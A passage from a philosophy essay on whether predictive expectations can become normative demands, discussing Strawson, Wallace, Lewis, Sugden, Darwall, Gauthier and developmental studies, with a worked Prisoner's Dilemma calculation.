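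Strawson describes indignation as resentment on behalf of another, where one's own interest and dignity are not involved. Historical cases show this better than current ones, where a sceptic could argue that the reader's own interest or dignity is usually involved. Someone who reads about a landlord cheating tenants in another city may rent a flat too, and would benefit if landlords everywhere feared exposure. But people also become indignant when they read about Alfred Dreyfus, the French officer whom a military court wrongly convicted of treason in 1894. Everyone concerned is long dead, so nothing a reader feels now could deter them. The indignation makes sense only if the reader thinks the French army owed Dreyfus a fair trial, whether or not anyone else stood to gain from it.

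Strawson imagines a "moral solipsist", who resents injuries to himself and feels guilty about injuring others but is never indignant about what people do to one another. He doubts that such a person is more than a conceptual possibility. The solipsist's resentment would also be strange. If he objects to a thief taking his wallet because people shouldn't steal, he has the same reason to object when the thief takes someone else's. If he objects only because the wallet was his, it is hard to see why the thief should accept that as a reason.

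Strawson reserved "moral" for attitudes one can have on others' behalf, such as indignation, which makes resentment look merely personal. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, treats resentment as no less moral than indignation and reports that Strawson later conceded his division was too narrow. The two attitudes seem to differ in who has the claim, as with the daughter and her parent in Hawley's example.

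### Demands without resentment

In a typical case of blame, people revise their beliefs and plans, have feelings and perhaps impose sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that theorists have to ask which of these responses constitute blame. If people can make a demand without any resentment, Wallace may have picked the wrong response for his definition.

Watson cites Mohandas Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who confronted their oppressors and demanded that they change, but came much closer than most people to doing so without malice. Watson concludes that it may be possible to hold people responsible without any retributive sentiment.

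Wallace's account allows two replies. Gandhi and King may have believed that resentment would be appropriate without feeling it, which would satisfy the second half of the definition. Or they may have felt resentment without malice, which is possible if, as Wallace argues, anger need not include a wish to harm. King's letter from Birmingham jail expresses a grievance but no wish to hurt anyone.

If a fourteen-year-old takes £40 from her father's wallet, he might forgive her as soon as he finds out but still want the money back and an explanation. For Strawson, to forgive is to forswear resentment, which suggests that there was something to forswear. Wallace adds that resentment usually remains warranted when people forgive, and that they set it aside because the other person's response gives them good reason to. So the father can forgive his daughter and still believe that resentment would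 have been appropriate.

But suppose the father thinks resentment would never have been appropriate, because it is foolish to resent one's own child, yet still says she owes him £40. Wallace could reply that the father is partly taking the objective stance, and that his demand is a way of bringing her up. That is sometimes true of parents, but it seems wrong about this father if he would say the same to a daughter of thirty.

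The Stoics make the problem sharper. The emperor Marcus Aurelius wrote against anger and also spent many days judging lawsuits. A Stoic judge might train himself out of resentment and indignation and sincerely believe that neither is ever appropriate. He would meet neither half of the definition, so by that definition he wouldn't hold anybody to anything, even while ordering a debtor to pay. Wallace calls the Stoic project of self-sufficiency quixotic, and perhaps no human being could complete it, but the objection requires only that such a judge be possible. A better reply distinguishes two meanings of "appropriate". The judge may think that resentment would *fit* what the debtor did but would be bad for whoever felt it. If he denies even that it would fit, while insisting that the debtor wronged the lender, the definition seems to be false of him.

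T. M. Scanlon's theory of blame offers a more general alternative. On this theory, to blame someone is to judge that their attitudes have damaged their relationship with you, and to change the relationship as that judgement makes appropriate. If a colleague repeats something you told them in confidence, you might stop confiding in them and no longer think of them as a friend. You could do this without anger. *Blame vs. Forgiveness* (2007), a blog post on the theory, suggests that a person who forgives makes the same judgement but chooses to restore the relationship.

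Wallace describes Scanlon's account as a "withdrawal" account and contrasts withdrawal with resentment, which shows that the relationship still matters to the person who resents. A friend who rings up and shouts still wants an answer, while one who quietly stops ringing may have given up on getting one. This raises a difficulty for Scanlon, because withdrawal looks much like a forecaster's response to bad news. It counts as blame because it involves the judgement that the colleague fell short of what friends owe each other. Scanlon also follows Hieronymi in thinking that forgiveness is warranted only if the wrongdoer acknowledges the wrong and takes steps to put things right, so his theory still includes the demand even though it makes anger optional.

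Wallace now concedes that blame takes many forms and that resentment, indignation and guilt are central to only one of them. The concession is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that resentment is a necessary mark of holding someone to a standard.

### Resentment without an endorsed demand

The link can also fail in the other direction. Suppose a woman grew up in a strict religious community that forbade dancing. She left years ago and sees nothing wrong with dancing, but she still feels guilty whenever she dances at a wedding. If guilt marks a demand, it is unclear what she is demanding of herself.

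Wallace answers by separating holding someone to an expectation from thinking that the expectation is justified. The woman no longer accepts any reason for the rule against dancing, but she still holds herself to it, in the sense that she feels guilty when she breaks it. Her guilt therefore marks a normative expectation, though one she would like to be rid of. This seems like a fair description of her, and it explains why Wallace doesn't define guilt simply as the belief that one has done wrong, since she feels guilty without believing that.

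But Wallace adds a condition for *moral* blame. According to *Taking Demands Out of Blame*, he describes the negative reactive emotions as responses to the violation of "moral obligations that we accept". The woman's guilt doesn't meet this condition, so it can show that she is in the grip of a rule but not that she makes a moral demand.

Anger at a computer needs a different answer. Someone who loses an afternoon's work may shout that the machine did it on purpose. Wallace can say that this is plain anger or frustration, because the person doesn't really hold the computer to anything. Their later behavior is evidence of this, since they check the backup and perhaps buy another computer, but don't wait for an apology or wonder whether to forgive the machine. If someone did wait for an apology, they would be holding the computer to an expectation, and would be mistaken about what kind of thing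 it is.

People can also display resentment without having a grievance. Wallace describes a boss who shouts at subordinates and throws plates at the wall when something goes wrong, often through the boss's own mistake. The anger keeps everyone deferential, but the staff cannot put anything right because they did nothing wrong. Wallace sees a related problem in political movements and social media that give people already primed for anger something to be angry about. A display of resentment is therefore weak evidence of a normative expectation until we know what it is about and what would satisfy it.

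### Whether the belief does all the work

These replies rely on the idea of a wrong. The computer's owner isn't really resentful, because a computer can't wrong anyone, and the oven fault removes the tenant's resentment because the neighbour turns out not to have wronged the tenant. But if we need the idea of a wrong to say what resentment is, we can't also use resentment to explain what it is to regard something as a wrong. The explanation would be circular, because it would define holding someone to an expectation as being liable to the kind of anger people feel when someone breaches an expectation they hold that person to.

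One could try to break the circle by identifying resentment through its characteristic feelings, facial expressions and impulses, without mentioning wrongs. The philosopher Allan Gibbard took this kind of approach in 1990. He treated guilt and anger as natural patterns of response and defined wrongness by when it makes sense to have them. But someone who shouts at a computer may have much the same feelings and impulses as someone who resents a person. To tell the cases apart, we have to ask what each of them thinks the target has done.

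Another option is to accept the circle. Buying and selling can't be explained separately either, yet nobody finds them mysterious. When Jonathan Bennett tried to define the reactive attitudes more strictly and admitted that he had failed, Strawson replied that it didn't matter if there was no strict definition to be found. Accepting the circle is reasonable for describing human life, where we already know resentment when we see it. It is less helpful when people disagree about whether a being has normative expectations, because those who doubt that it does will also doubt that it feels resentment.

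The remaining option is to explain resentment through the belief that someone has wronged one, and accept that the belief comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories on which blame is itself a kind of judgement. The 2017 manuscript of *What's the Point of Blame?* gives an ordinary example of blame that involves little more than that. Someone can say "I blame the carpenter for the warped table top" quite calmly, unlike "How could you lie to me like that?" The calm customer can still complain, ask for a refund, accept an excuse about a faulty batch of wood, or let the matter go. Nearly everything that distinguishes a demand from a forecast is therefore still there without the anger. A customer who had the anger without the belief would be in the same position as the person shouting at the computer.

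A related dispute is whether people are responsible *because* they are appropriate targets of reactive attitudes, as one popular reading of Strawson holds. Maria Alvarez's *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and 'The Problem of Blame'* (2021) argues that later philosophers have projected this theory onto his lecture. Carty's *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility* (2025) sets out an argument against the theory itself. Responsibility comes in degrees. A teenager, for example, may be slightly more responsible at fifteen than at fourteen. If resentment is too coarse to register such small differences, it can't be what determines how responsible people are.

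But believing that someone has done wrong is probably not sufficient for a demand. Suppose a landlord has promised to repaint the hallway by 1 May and does it on 8 May. A tenant may believe that this broke the agreement and wronged everyone in the building, yet not care at all. This tenant does not seem to hold the landlord to the date. Resentment would supply what is missing, since it makes people notice a breach, remember it and press their claim. But someone who takes the breach as a reason to object could perhaps do all of this calmly, as the customer with the warped table does. So a demand may require that the belief influence what a person attends to and does, but not that the person have any particular feeling.

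If a belief with that kind of influence is enough, then resentment is good evidence of a normative expectation in creatures like us, much as fever is evidence of infection, but the expectation can exist without it. Showing that a being felt nothing would then not show that it had no normative expectations. One would have to show that it could not believe that someone had wronged it, or that such a belief could not move it to object. Conversely, anyone who attributes normative expectations to a being without feelings has to explain what it means for that being to believe it was wronged, without saying that resentment would be appropriate. A belief that someone has broken a rule, or that most people would disapprove, would not be enough, because a forecaster can hold both beliefs.

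## Whether predictions can turn into demands

Someone who believes that another person broke a rule may not hold them to it. But demands might develop from predictions. Neighbors get used to each other's habits, plan around them, and object when someone changes a habit without warning. If this process can turn a prediction into a demand, the two kinds of expectation are much closer than they have seemed so far.

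### Lewis on convention

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis worked out how far people can coordinate through prediction and shared interest. One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people then called back, each got a busy signal, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled into a pattern in which the original caller called back and the other person waited, although the opposite pattern would have worked just as well.

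Grimalda (2001), in *A Survey on the Nature, Reasons for Compliance and Emergence of Social Norms*, sets out Lewis's definition. A regularity in some recurring situation is a convention in a population if the following things are true and are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on):

- Everyone conforms to the regularity.
- Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
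- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone prefers that the last person conform too, if all the others do.
- Everyone would have felt the same about some alternative regularity, if people had settled on that one instead.

This definition doesn't mention obligation. The caller rings back because they want to go on talking and predict that the other person is waiting. But Lewis thought that conventions are usually norms as well. He reasoned that the other person wants the caller to ring back and has good reason to expect it. He also presumed that, other things being equal, people ought to do what others prefer, especially when those others reasonably expect it. A caller who doesn't ring back will therefore surprise the other person, who will probably think less of them.

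So the "ought" is a premise, and the convention only settles what that premise requires in Oberlin, which is ringing back. Someone who didn't already think they should take account of what others want would learn from the convention only what people are likely to do. A population of predictors, even one made up of language models, could have a convention without any of them holding the others to it. *Conventions, Norms and Law* (Verbeek 2010) also adds something to convention, analysing social norms as conventions backed by emotional dispositions, including resentment and indignation.

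Conventions of Lewis's kind also cover few of the cases where demands matter most. Unlike the Oberlin caller, a borrower gains by cheating. Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, argues for this reason that conventions explain only a small range of social norms. She describes experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which people playing firms punished workers for shirking at their own expense, even when they would never deal with those workers again. Car A at the junction would have had no reason to punish anyone at its own expense.

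### Sugden on resentment

The economist Robert Sugden tries to derive something more like a demand from regular behaviour. *Normative expectations* (Sugden, 1998) describes a bridge on his drive to work that is too narrow for two vehicles. There are no priority signs, but when two cars approach from opposite ends, the one nearer to the bridge keeps its speed and the other gives way. Sugden thinks drivers follow this rule mainly because both suffer if they meet in the middle.

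His further claim is that people resent those who frustrate their expectations, and dislike being resented. Applied to the bridge, the argument goes like this:

1. Drivers follow the rule so regularly that anyone can predict it from experience.
2. A driver who is nearer to the bridge relies on this prediction and drives on.
3. An oncoming driver ignores the rule, and she has to reverse.
4. She resents him for frustrating a well-founded expectation at her cost.
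5. Other drivers know that people react like this, and would feel uncomfortable or guilty about provoking it.
6. They therefore have another reason to follow the rule, which makes it still more predictable.

The first three steps involve only predictions and losses. The "ought" appears in step 4, with the word "resents". If "resents" means hostility towards whoever caused the loss, the step is plausible, but the driver need not think that anyone wronged her. If it means resentment in Strawson's sense, she already believes the other driver disregarded what he owed her, and we still need to know where she got that belief.

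Sugden could reply that people come to feel entitled to whatever they are used to getting. Someone who has sat in the same chair at an evening class for six weeks, for example, is likely to feel wronged on finding another person in it. Grimalda points out that Sugden wants to describe how people think they ought to behave and doesn't claim to show how they should. The fact that the feeling is common may be enough for that purpose.

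In Sugden's theory, which he developed further in *The Motivating Power of Expectations* (2000), people weigh their own material gain against living up to what others expect to receive. This ties the motive closely to the prediction, which seems right for tipping. As a simplified example, suppose a taxi driver expects a £3 tip, and the passenger minds each pound of shortfall more than losing a pound of their own. The passenger will tip £3. If tips in the town fall to £1, the same passenger will tip £1, and if everyone else stops tipping, so will the passenger.

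Sugden also drops Lewis's requirement that people's interests broadly coincide. For example, two people may want the same object. If both insist, they fight and each loses 2. If only one insists, that person gains 2 and the other gets nothing. If neither insists, they share it and gain 1 each. A rule that lets the current holder keep the object is stable, because a challenger who fights loses 2. But the rule may leave the same person with nothing every time.

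Grimalda objects that this comes close to saying that slaves obeyed because their masters would otherwise resent them. He also doubts that such expectations would be stable. A master who knows how much a slave suffers by obeying has reason to doubt that the slave will keep obeying, and the slave has reason to expect that doubt. Sugden may still be right that the masters would feel resentment, since they did resent slaves for running away. But the slaves owed them nothing, so such resentment can't show that a demand is justified.

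### A belief combined with a goal

*The Prescriptive Destiny of Predictive Attitudes* (Castelfranchi, Giardini and colleagues, 2003) defines an expectation as the belief that something will happen combined with the goal that it should. A woman who believes her neighbour will drive past at eight has a forecast. If she also wants a lift, she has an expectation, and if he drives past without stopping, she will want him to stop next time as well as wanting a better forecast.

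Castelfranchi and colleagues then describe how norms can arise through conventions. Suppose the neighbour stops every morning. After a few months the woman gives up her bus pass, and he knows it. Her wish for a lift now works as an unspoken request, and his stopping works as an answer to it. If everyone on the street comes to want and expect the same of any driver with an empty seat, they will soon complain to a newcomer who drives past the bus stop alone.

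The goal explains why people try to change the behaviour that disappointed them, which a prediction alone cannot explain. But a prediction and a goal together are still not a demand. A football fan may be confident that the opposing goalkeeper will drop the ball, and badly want him to. If the goalkeeper catches it, he has frustrated the fan's expectation without wronging the fan.

The fan has no standard by which the goalkeeper should have dropped the ball. *Taught rules* suggests how such standards might arise in a group where people already share things equally. Once members watch and correct newcomers, equal sharing becomes a shared rule rather than just common behaviour. This plausibly explains when a habit becomes a norm. But a person who corrects a newcomer already treats the newcomer's conduct as a mistake, so the "ought" comes from the correction, not the habit.

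### The cost of surprising other people

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, offer a biological explanation of why people feel they should do what others expect, even when they have no reputation to gain. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and dealing with unexpected events adds to the cost. The theory follows two people, Amelia and Bob, who are constantly predicting each other:

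1. Amelia does something Bob didn't predict.
2. Bob revises his picture of her, and his behaviour may change as a result.
3. Amelia usually can't tell exactly how it will change, so her predictions about Bob get worse.
4. Correcting them costs her energy, and the uncertainty is often unpleasant.
5. She learns to expect this, and becomes anxious at the thought of doing what Bob doesn't expect.

If *b* is what Amelia does and *p* is what Bob predicted, her cost in the model is proportional to |*b* − *p*|, the size of the gap between them. The anxiety in step 5 is the "sense of should", and Amelia can feel it even if Bob wouldn't punish her or disapprove of her. This would explain why people suppress a cough in a quiet hallway, or sit through a lecture when they need the toilet. Theriault and colleagues add that Amelia can't always conform, or she would become a doormat. She has to weigh predictability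 against food, safety and her other needs.

The theory is about what motivates Amelia, but a demand would have to come from Bob, and in the model, Bob is only surprised. The size of his surprise also doesn't depend on whether she treats him better or worse than he predicted. If Amelia has ignored Bob for years and one day brings him soup, he may be as surprised as if a friend had insulted him, but only the insult gives him grounds for complaint. In a footnote, Theriault and colleagues even count automatic doors among the things that predict people, since a door "predicts" an empty space and opens when someone appears in it, though people have no obligation to keep that space empty.

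Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021), in *The epistemic value of conformity*, comment that the sense of should is intrinsically fragile if it is a motive for reducing uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that Amelia knows from experience that Bob sulks for exactly an hour when she lets him down and then returns to normal. Letting him down no longer makes him hard to predict, so she loses this reason not to do it.

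A related way of modelling agents distinguishes even less sharply between predicting and preferring. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a self-driving car that has to decide whether to cross a solid line to let an emergency vehicle pass. The model represents the car's preferences as probabilities of what it will observe, and the legal context changes those probabilities. A "should" can therefore have the same mathematical form as a prediction, but here it guides only the car's own conduct and gives the car no claim against a driver who fails to make way.

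### Predicted abuse and Kant's walks

If demands were predictions, they would disappear when people came to predict something worse. For example, a woman's husband hits her most Fridays when he comes home from the pub. She predicts this accurately and sends the children to their grandmother's. Calculated as in the taxi tip example, his violence involves no shortfall, because he treats her as she predicted. Calculated as in the Amelia and Bob example, he would surprise her only by leaving her alone. Yet she can rightly demand that he stop. In *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons*, the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun (2024) makes the same point about whole societies, saying that people typically remain accountable even amid genocide or widespread corruption.

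Kant's neighbours used him as a clock, and their reliance on him illustrates the opposite problem. Suppose a baker takes his loaves out of the oven when Kant passes on his daily walk. One afternoon Kant stays at home to read, and the bread burns. Kant had no obligation to go for a walk, even though the baker's prediction was well founded and he relied on it, wanted it to come true and lost a batch of bread when it didn't.

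Sugden's best reply about the wife is that her expectations don't come only from her husband. Most people she has met don't hit each other, and by that measure he treats her far worse than she could expect. This reply doesn't help if she lives in a village where most husbands hit their wives. She could still object without any local regularity to support her, as the early abolitionist did in a slave-owning town.

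Sugden can say that the baker may well resent Kant, and that Kant might feel bad if he found out. That is possible, but the baker would probably drop his complaint after thinking about it, while the driver who had to reverse off the bridge would not. Both cases involve prediction and loss, so these don't explain the difference. People also seem to be selective about which expectations they try to meet. Heintz, Celse and colleagues (2015), in *Facing expectations*, argue that people who share money in dictator games do so to avoid disappointing their partners, but that people disregard some other expectations.

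Castelfranchi and colleagues have a better reply about Kant, because their account allows what the two people communicate to matter. If the baker had told Kant about the loaves, and Kant had smiled and said that he never missed a day, then Kant should at least have sent word that he wasn't coming. Much slighter signals can have a similar effect. In an example from *The Sense of Commitment*, a passenger tosses her book onto the window seat and steps back into the aisle, and the person in the aisle seat feels they ought to get up.

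However, Kant is just as likely to go for his walk whether or not he has talked to the baker. The conversation matters because he encouraged the baker to rely on him, and there is already a demand that people not encourage others to rely on them and then carelessly leave them with the loss. As with Lewis, the expectation determines what an existing demand requires. Nor can the belief-and-goal account explain the abused wife's claim by saying that she keeps her goal after losing the belief, because the football fan had a goal too and it gave him no claim on the goalkeeper.

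Theriault and colleagues can avoid the first case because they distinguish the sense of should from moral obligation. By moral obligation they mean acting on a personal value even when this goes against what others expect, as when someone tells a painful truth. Kant might well have felt uneasy about staying in, just as a regular at a café can feel awkward about having coffee somewhere else for a day, although the owner has no right to their business. So the theory may be right about the feeling, but people can have it even when nobody is entitled to demand anything of them.

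Theriault-Brown's later article *Our brains use morality to save energy* extends the idea to morality and argues that moral feelings enforce rules that make our behaviour predictable to ourselves and others. The violent husband is a problem for this extension because he is already predictable.

### What is ordinary and what people count on

Predictions can limit demands without producing them. On Hieronymi's reading of Strawson, what is ordinary among human beings limits what they can demand of one another. People exempt a two-year-old because he lacks capacities that most people have. If nobody had those capacities, we could not treat everyone as an exception, so the standard would have to change. For example, we forgive an acquaintance for forgetting our birthday because people often forget dates. If everyone remembered dates effortlessly, the same lapse might look like a snub.

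The village wives' demands stand if this limit depends on what people are ordinarily able to do. Hitting one's wife is ordinary there, but the husbands don't hit the policeman or the priest, so they can evidently control themselves. A limit based on what people ordinarily do would excuse any wrong that enough people committed, and it is hard to see why anyone should accept that.

Calhoun connects normative and empirical expectations through what people count on from one another. On her view, being accountable requires only a capacity to live up to norms, and that capacity may still need developing. She describes a graduate student from China who came to the United States not knowing how people queue in a grocery store. Nobody could have predicted that the student would follow the local rules, or fairly blamed her for breaking them. But Calhoun objects to theories that would therefore not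 count the student as a responsible person there, since she could learn the rules and also criticise them.

In everyday life, people assume more than this. They fall asleep on trains beside strangers and eat food cooked by people they will never meet. Calhoun calls this default trust. People who trust in this way expect others to know and follow the basic norms, so their expectation is both a demand and a prediction.

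When someone breaks a norm of this kind, people are often baffled as well as angry. Calhoun cites the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had his students behave like lodgers in their family homes, calling their parents "Mr" and "Mrs" and speaking only when spoken to. Some relatives accused them of being selfish or rude. Others asked whether they were ill, or treated it as a joke. A shopkeeper who catches a notorious thief stealing again may be just as angry as these relatives, but won't be baffled.

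Calhoun also reverses the order of explanation, arguing that much of the time people predict that others will behave well *because* they think those others understand what they ought to do and are disposed to do it. Heidi Maibom's commentary on Calhoun's lectures puts less weight on prediction and more on effective strategies for dealing with cooperation problems. But the reversed order seems to describe many ordinary cases. If 99 out of 100 customers pay at a farm shop with an honesty box, and the same share pay at one with a guard and a locked gate, the two owners can make the same forecast. Only the first owner relies on customers to pay because they should. A regular customer who found a guard at the honesty box might feel insulted, even if the owner still predicted that 99 out of 100 would pay.

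## Whether a moral partner must hold normative expectations

The farm shop owner with the guard could trade with customers for years without ever thinking that they *should* pay, and it isn't obvious what would be missing. One argument says that such an owner would not be a moral partner to anybody:

1. Moral partners owe things to each other.
2. To be owed something as a partner is to be able to claim it.
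3. To claim something from someone is to hold them to it.
4. A being that only predicts treats a betrayal as information, and holds nobody to anything.
5. So a being that only predicts is not a moral partner.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of a moral partner. Car A illustrates premise 4, since it learned from B's twentieth cut-in only what B was likely to do next. Premises 2 and 3 need more support. The best-known source of that support is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006).

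### The authority to make a demand

If someone is standing on your foot, you could tell them that it hurts and hope that they care about pain. That would give them a reason to move, but a bystander could point out the same reason, and it would apply equally if they were standing on a dog's paw. Or you could demand that they get off, which gives them a reason that depends on your authority to make that demand. Darwall calls this a *second-personal reason*, because one person addresses it to another. He explains in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* that such a reason always makes the other person answerable. They may not have to comply, but they must at least consider the claim.

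The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Second-Person Standpoint* discusses a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, a private who refuses in some sense wrongs the sergeant, whereas a private who ignored a doctor's advice to do push-ups would only be unwise. The private's reason to obey also doesn't depend on whether the push-ups do any good. According to the review, Darwall thinks that a valid demand, the authority to make it, the reason it gives and accountability to the person who makes it can be explained only in terms of one another. On this view, premise 3 is close to true by definition, because making a claim on someone already involves treating them as accountable.

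In 3:AM Magazine's *From the Second Person*, Darwall applies the idea to the interview itself. Because he had accepted an invitation to take part, the interviewer had the standing to send him a long list of questions "with the expectation (not just the prediction)" that he would answer. Without his agreement, the interviewer would have lacked that standing.

People do sometimes make claims without holding anyone to anything. A debt collector may read the same script to forty people a day and not care whether any of them pays. But the collector is claiming the money for a lender, so this only moves the question to the lender. (That is also why companies are hard to classify.)

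### Trust and reliance

The literature on trust seems to support premise 4. Baier gives the example of customers who learn that someone has poisoned food at their local shop. They may have to keep shopping there, but they now rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, whereas before they trusted other people not to wish them harm. The shop might even be safer than before. For Baier, trust is reliance on someone's good will, and only a person who trusts can be betrayed or let down.

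Good will is not quite enough, as another of Baier's examples shows. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to make it look better may have only good intentions. The parents can still complain, because they trusted the babysitter only with looking after the child. So a person who trusts also has a view about what the other person may and may not do.

In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), Richard Holton argues that to trust someone is to rely on them from the participant stance, which includes being ready to have reactive attitudes such as feeling betrayed if they let you down. He imagines a shopkeeper who learns that a new employee has been convicted of petty theft but decides to trust him with the till. The shopkeeper need not believe that the employee will be honest. Although people can't simply decide to believe something, they can decide to treat someone as owing them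 honesty.

A being that only predicts could rely on the employee but could not trust him in Holton's sense. It might still be a partner, because partners often don't trust each other. Two armies may agree to a truce to collect their wounded while keeping snipers in position in case the other side is lying. Each still owes it to the other not to shoot, and can protest if the other does.

A betrayal also doesn't require anyone to feel betrayed. A man whose business partner has been secretly stealing from him for years has been betrayed, even if he dies without finding out. Premise 4 requires only the weaker claim that he *could* have seen the theft as a betrayal. A being that only predicts could learn everything about the theft and still see only that its prediction was wrong.

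### Infants and what we owe them

Infants seem to be a counterexample to premise 2. Parents owe a baby food and warmth, and the baby can't claim either. The same goes for a dog whose owner has shut it in a hot car. A defender of the argument will reply that infants and dogs are moral patients, while the premise only covers what people owe to *partners*. That reply works, but it may make the premise true by definition unless there is some real difference between owing something to a partner and owing it to a patient.

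Premise 2 is a substantive claim, because what we owe a partner depends partly on what the partner says. A partner can insist, refuse or release us from a duty, whereas what we owe a baby depends on what is good for it. A nurse who vaccinates a screaming baby, for example, is doing what the baby needs despite the screaming. But an adult who says "no, thank you" releases the nurse from any duty to give the injection, even if refusing is foolish.

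The ability must be a general one. If a woman goes into hospital and a friend promises to feed her cats, the friend still owes it to her while she is under anaesthetic. She can't claim anything then, but she could yesterday and probably will be able to tomorrow.

### A saint who claims nothing

In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, the convict Jean Valjean steals a bishop's silver. When the police bring him back, the bishop tells them the silver was a gift and gives Valjean two candlesticks as well. The bishop gives up his claim, so he seems not to hold Valjean to anything, yet surely he can still be a moral partner.

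But only a person who has a claim can give it up. The bishop knows that the silver was his and that Valjean took it. He is also more demanding than he looks, since he tells Valjean that he must now use the money to become an honest man. Even a saint who demanded less could object on behalf of other people. The case shows that a partner need not press claims for their own benefit. This is consistent with the argument if we read premise 3 as being about what a partner is able to do.

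A harder case is the "deferential wife" whom the philosopher Thomas Hill described in 1973. She is devoted to serving her husband and does not think her own wishes give her any claim on him. Suppose she keeps every promise she makes to him and feels bad if she is late with dinner. When he forgets a promise to her, she thinks only that he is a forgetful man. She doesn't waive a claim as the bishop does, because it never occurs to her that she has one.

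Her husband still owes her what he promised, and she reliably responds to his claims on her. But he can't apologise to her in the ordinary way, because she will tell him there is nothing to apologise for. She can't forgive him either. It seems right to call her a partner who has been damaged, and it would be perverse to say that her husband has no obligations to her as a partner because she doesn't insist on them.

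### A psychopath who accepts no claims

The psychopath in philosophical examples has the opposite problem. (Real people with the diagnosis vary a great deal.) He is furious when a colleague takes credit for his work, and demands a public apology. The next week he takes credit for hers. When she complains, he fully understands what she wants and why other people would side with her, but he doesn't see this as a reason to do anything, except perhaps to be more careful.

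Holding others to demands is not enough to make someone a moral partner. A man might readily hold others to demands even though it is pointless for his colleague to tell him that he owes her something. She can only manage him, for example by threatening to go to their boss or by keeping dated copies of her drafts.

One could question whether the psychopath is really making demands at all. On Darwall's view, as *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (Korsgaard, 2007) puts it, when you issue a demand that you expect someone to take as a reason, you commit yourself to sharing something normative with them. The psychopath then has the same problem as Strawson's moral solipsist, because if his colleague must respect his work on the ground that it is *his*, he must respect hers. If he refuses to draw that conclusion, his outburst is hard to distinguish from pressure that happens to use moral words.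 But many ordinary hypocrites make genuine demands while breaking the same rules themselves, so inconsistency alone can't turn a demand into mere pressure. Hypocrites probably differ from the psychopath in that they can be embarrassed.

These cases show that holding other people to demands and recognising their demands on oneself are separate capacities, though the argument treats them as one. The deferential wife can recognise other people's demands but has little capacity to hold them to any. The psychopath can hold others to demands, or do something that resembles it, without recognising theirs. She is much closer to being a partner than the psychopath is. Darwall would want a partner to have both capacities, since he says in *Bipolar Obligation* that accountability entails a standing both to address legitimate claims and to be addressed by them.

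The two capacities are partly connected. If the deferential wife understands that her promise binds her because she gave her word and her husband counted on it, she knows enough to work out that his promise binds him. She hasn't applied this reasoning to herself, and she lacks the motive to say so. A friend might get her to see it in one conversation. It is therefore hard to imagine a being that fully recognised other people's claims but was *incapable* of understanding that it had claims of its own.

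The argument is stronger if it starts from recognising others' demands. A partner must be able to treat another's claim as a reason, and anyone who can do that can understand what it would be for someone to wrong them, even if they never object. Car A fails this test more clearly than the original test, because even a saint might not complain about lost turns, but a saint would not take B's turns whenever it was advantageous, as Car A does.

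### Gauthier's alternative

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) offers a way to reject premise 2 altogether. Gauthier is a contractarian, meaning he derives morality from what rational people would agree to for their own benefit, and he assumes they don't care about one another's interests. They need a disposition to keep agreements that benefit everyone, provided they expect the others to do the same, but they don't need any authority over each other.

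Gauthier calls people with this disposition *constrained maximisers*. A *straightforward maximiser* cheats whenever cheating pays. People are "translucent", so that others can often tell which kind they are but sometimes get it wrong. Gauthier then calculates which disposition does better. The payoffs from Bicchieri's Prisoner's Dilemma (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 4 for a cheat and 0 for the victim) will do for an example. Let

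- *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population
- *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate
- *q* be the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for its own kind and gets cheated.

In every other meeting both players defect. The average payoffs are then

constrained maximiser: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 3*rq*

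If half the population are constrained maximisers and *p* is 0.9, the result depends on how easy people are to fool. When *q* is 0.1, constrained maximisers average 1.40 and straightforward ones 1.15. When *q* is 0.3, the averages are 1.30 and 1.45, so straightforward maximisers do better. The averages are equal when *q* is 0.225.

None of this requires anyone to hold normative expectations of anyone else. In David Hume's example, two farmers' corn ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. Suppose the second farmer has already helped the first, who is moving abroad next month. If the first farmer is a constrained maximiser, he will help in return anyway. If he is a straightforward maximiser, he won't, and the second farmer will lose the corn and learn something about whom to deal with. For Gauthier's purposes, the second farmer need not also feel wronged.

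This is a serious objection to the argument, because the farmers' arrangement looks like a partnership. But a constrained maximiser does more than predict. It forgoes a gain because it made an agreement, even when nobody can punish it for cheating. So Gauthier also requires some recognition of demands, though it may be less than Darwall wants. If the second farmer asks the first why he came to help, the first might honestly answer that being the sort of person who helps tends to benefit him, without mentioning the second farmer's claim on him.

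The two views differ when a partner stops being useful. Suppose the farmers work together for twenty years, and then one has a stroke and can never again help with a harvest. He can still talk, object and ask for things. On Darwall's view, he has as much authority to make demands as before. Gauthier can say that the other farmer should honour any agreement they already have, but no new agreement would benefit them both. Gauthier accepts that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and people with severe congenital disabilities. Most people will see that as a reason to think mutual benefit explains only part of what partners owe each other.

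### Children who object to a puppet

Darwall's argument is about concepts, and people could have these concepts without using them much. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020), in *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*, propose treating his view as an account of how moral psychology works. If they are right, children should start making and accepting claims fairly early, and researchers should be able to distinguish this behavior from surprise.

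Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds with made-up games. In one, called "daxing", an adult used a wooden bat to push a block across a board and into a gutter. The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, then tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as equally good, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

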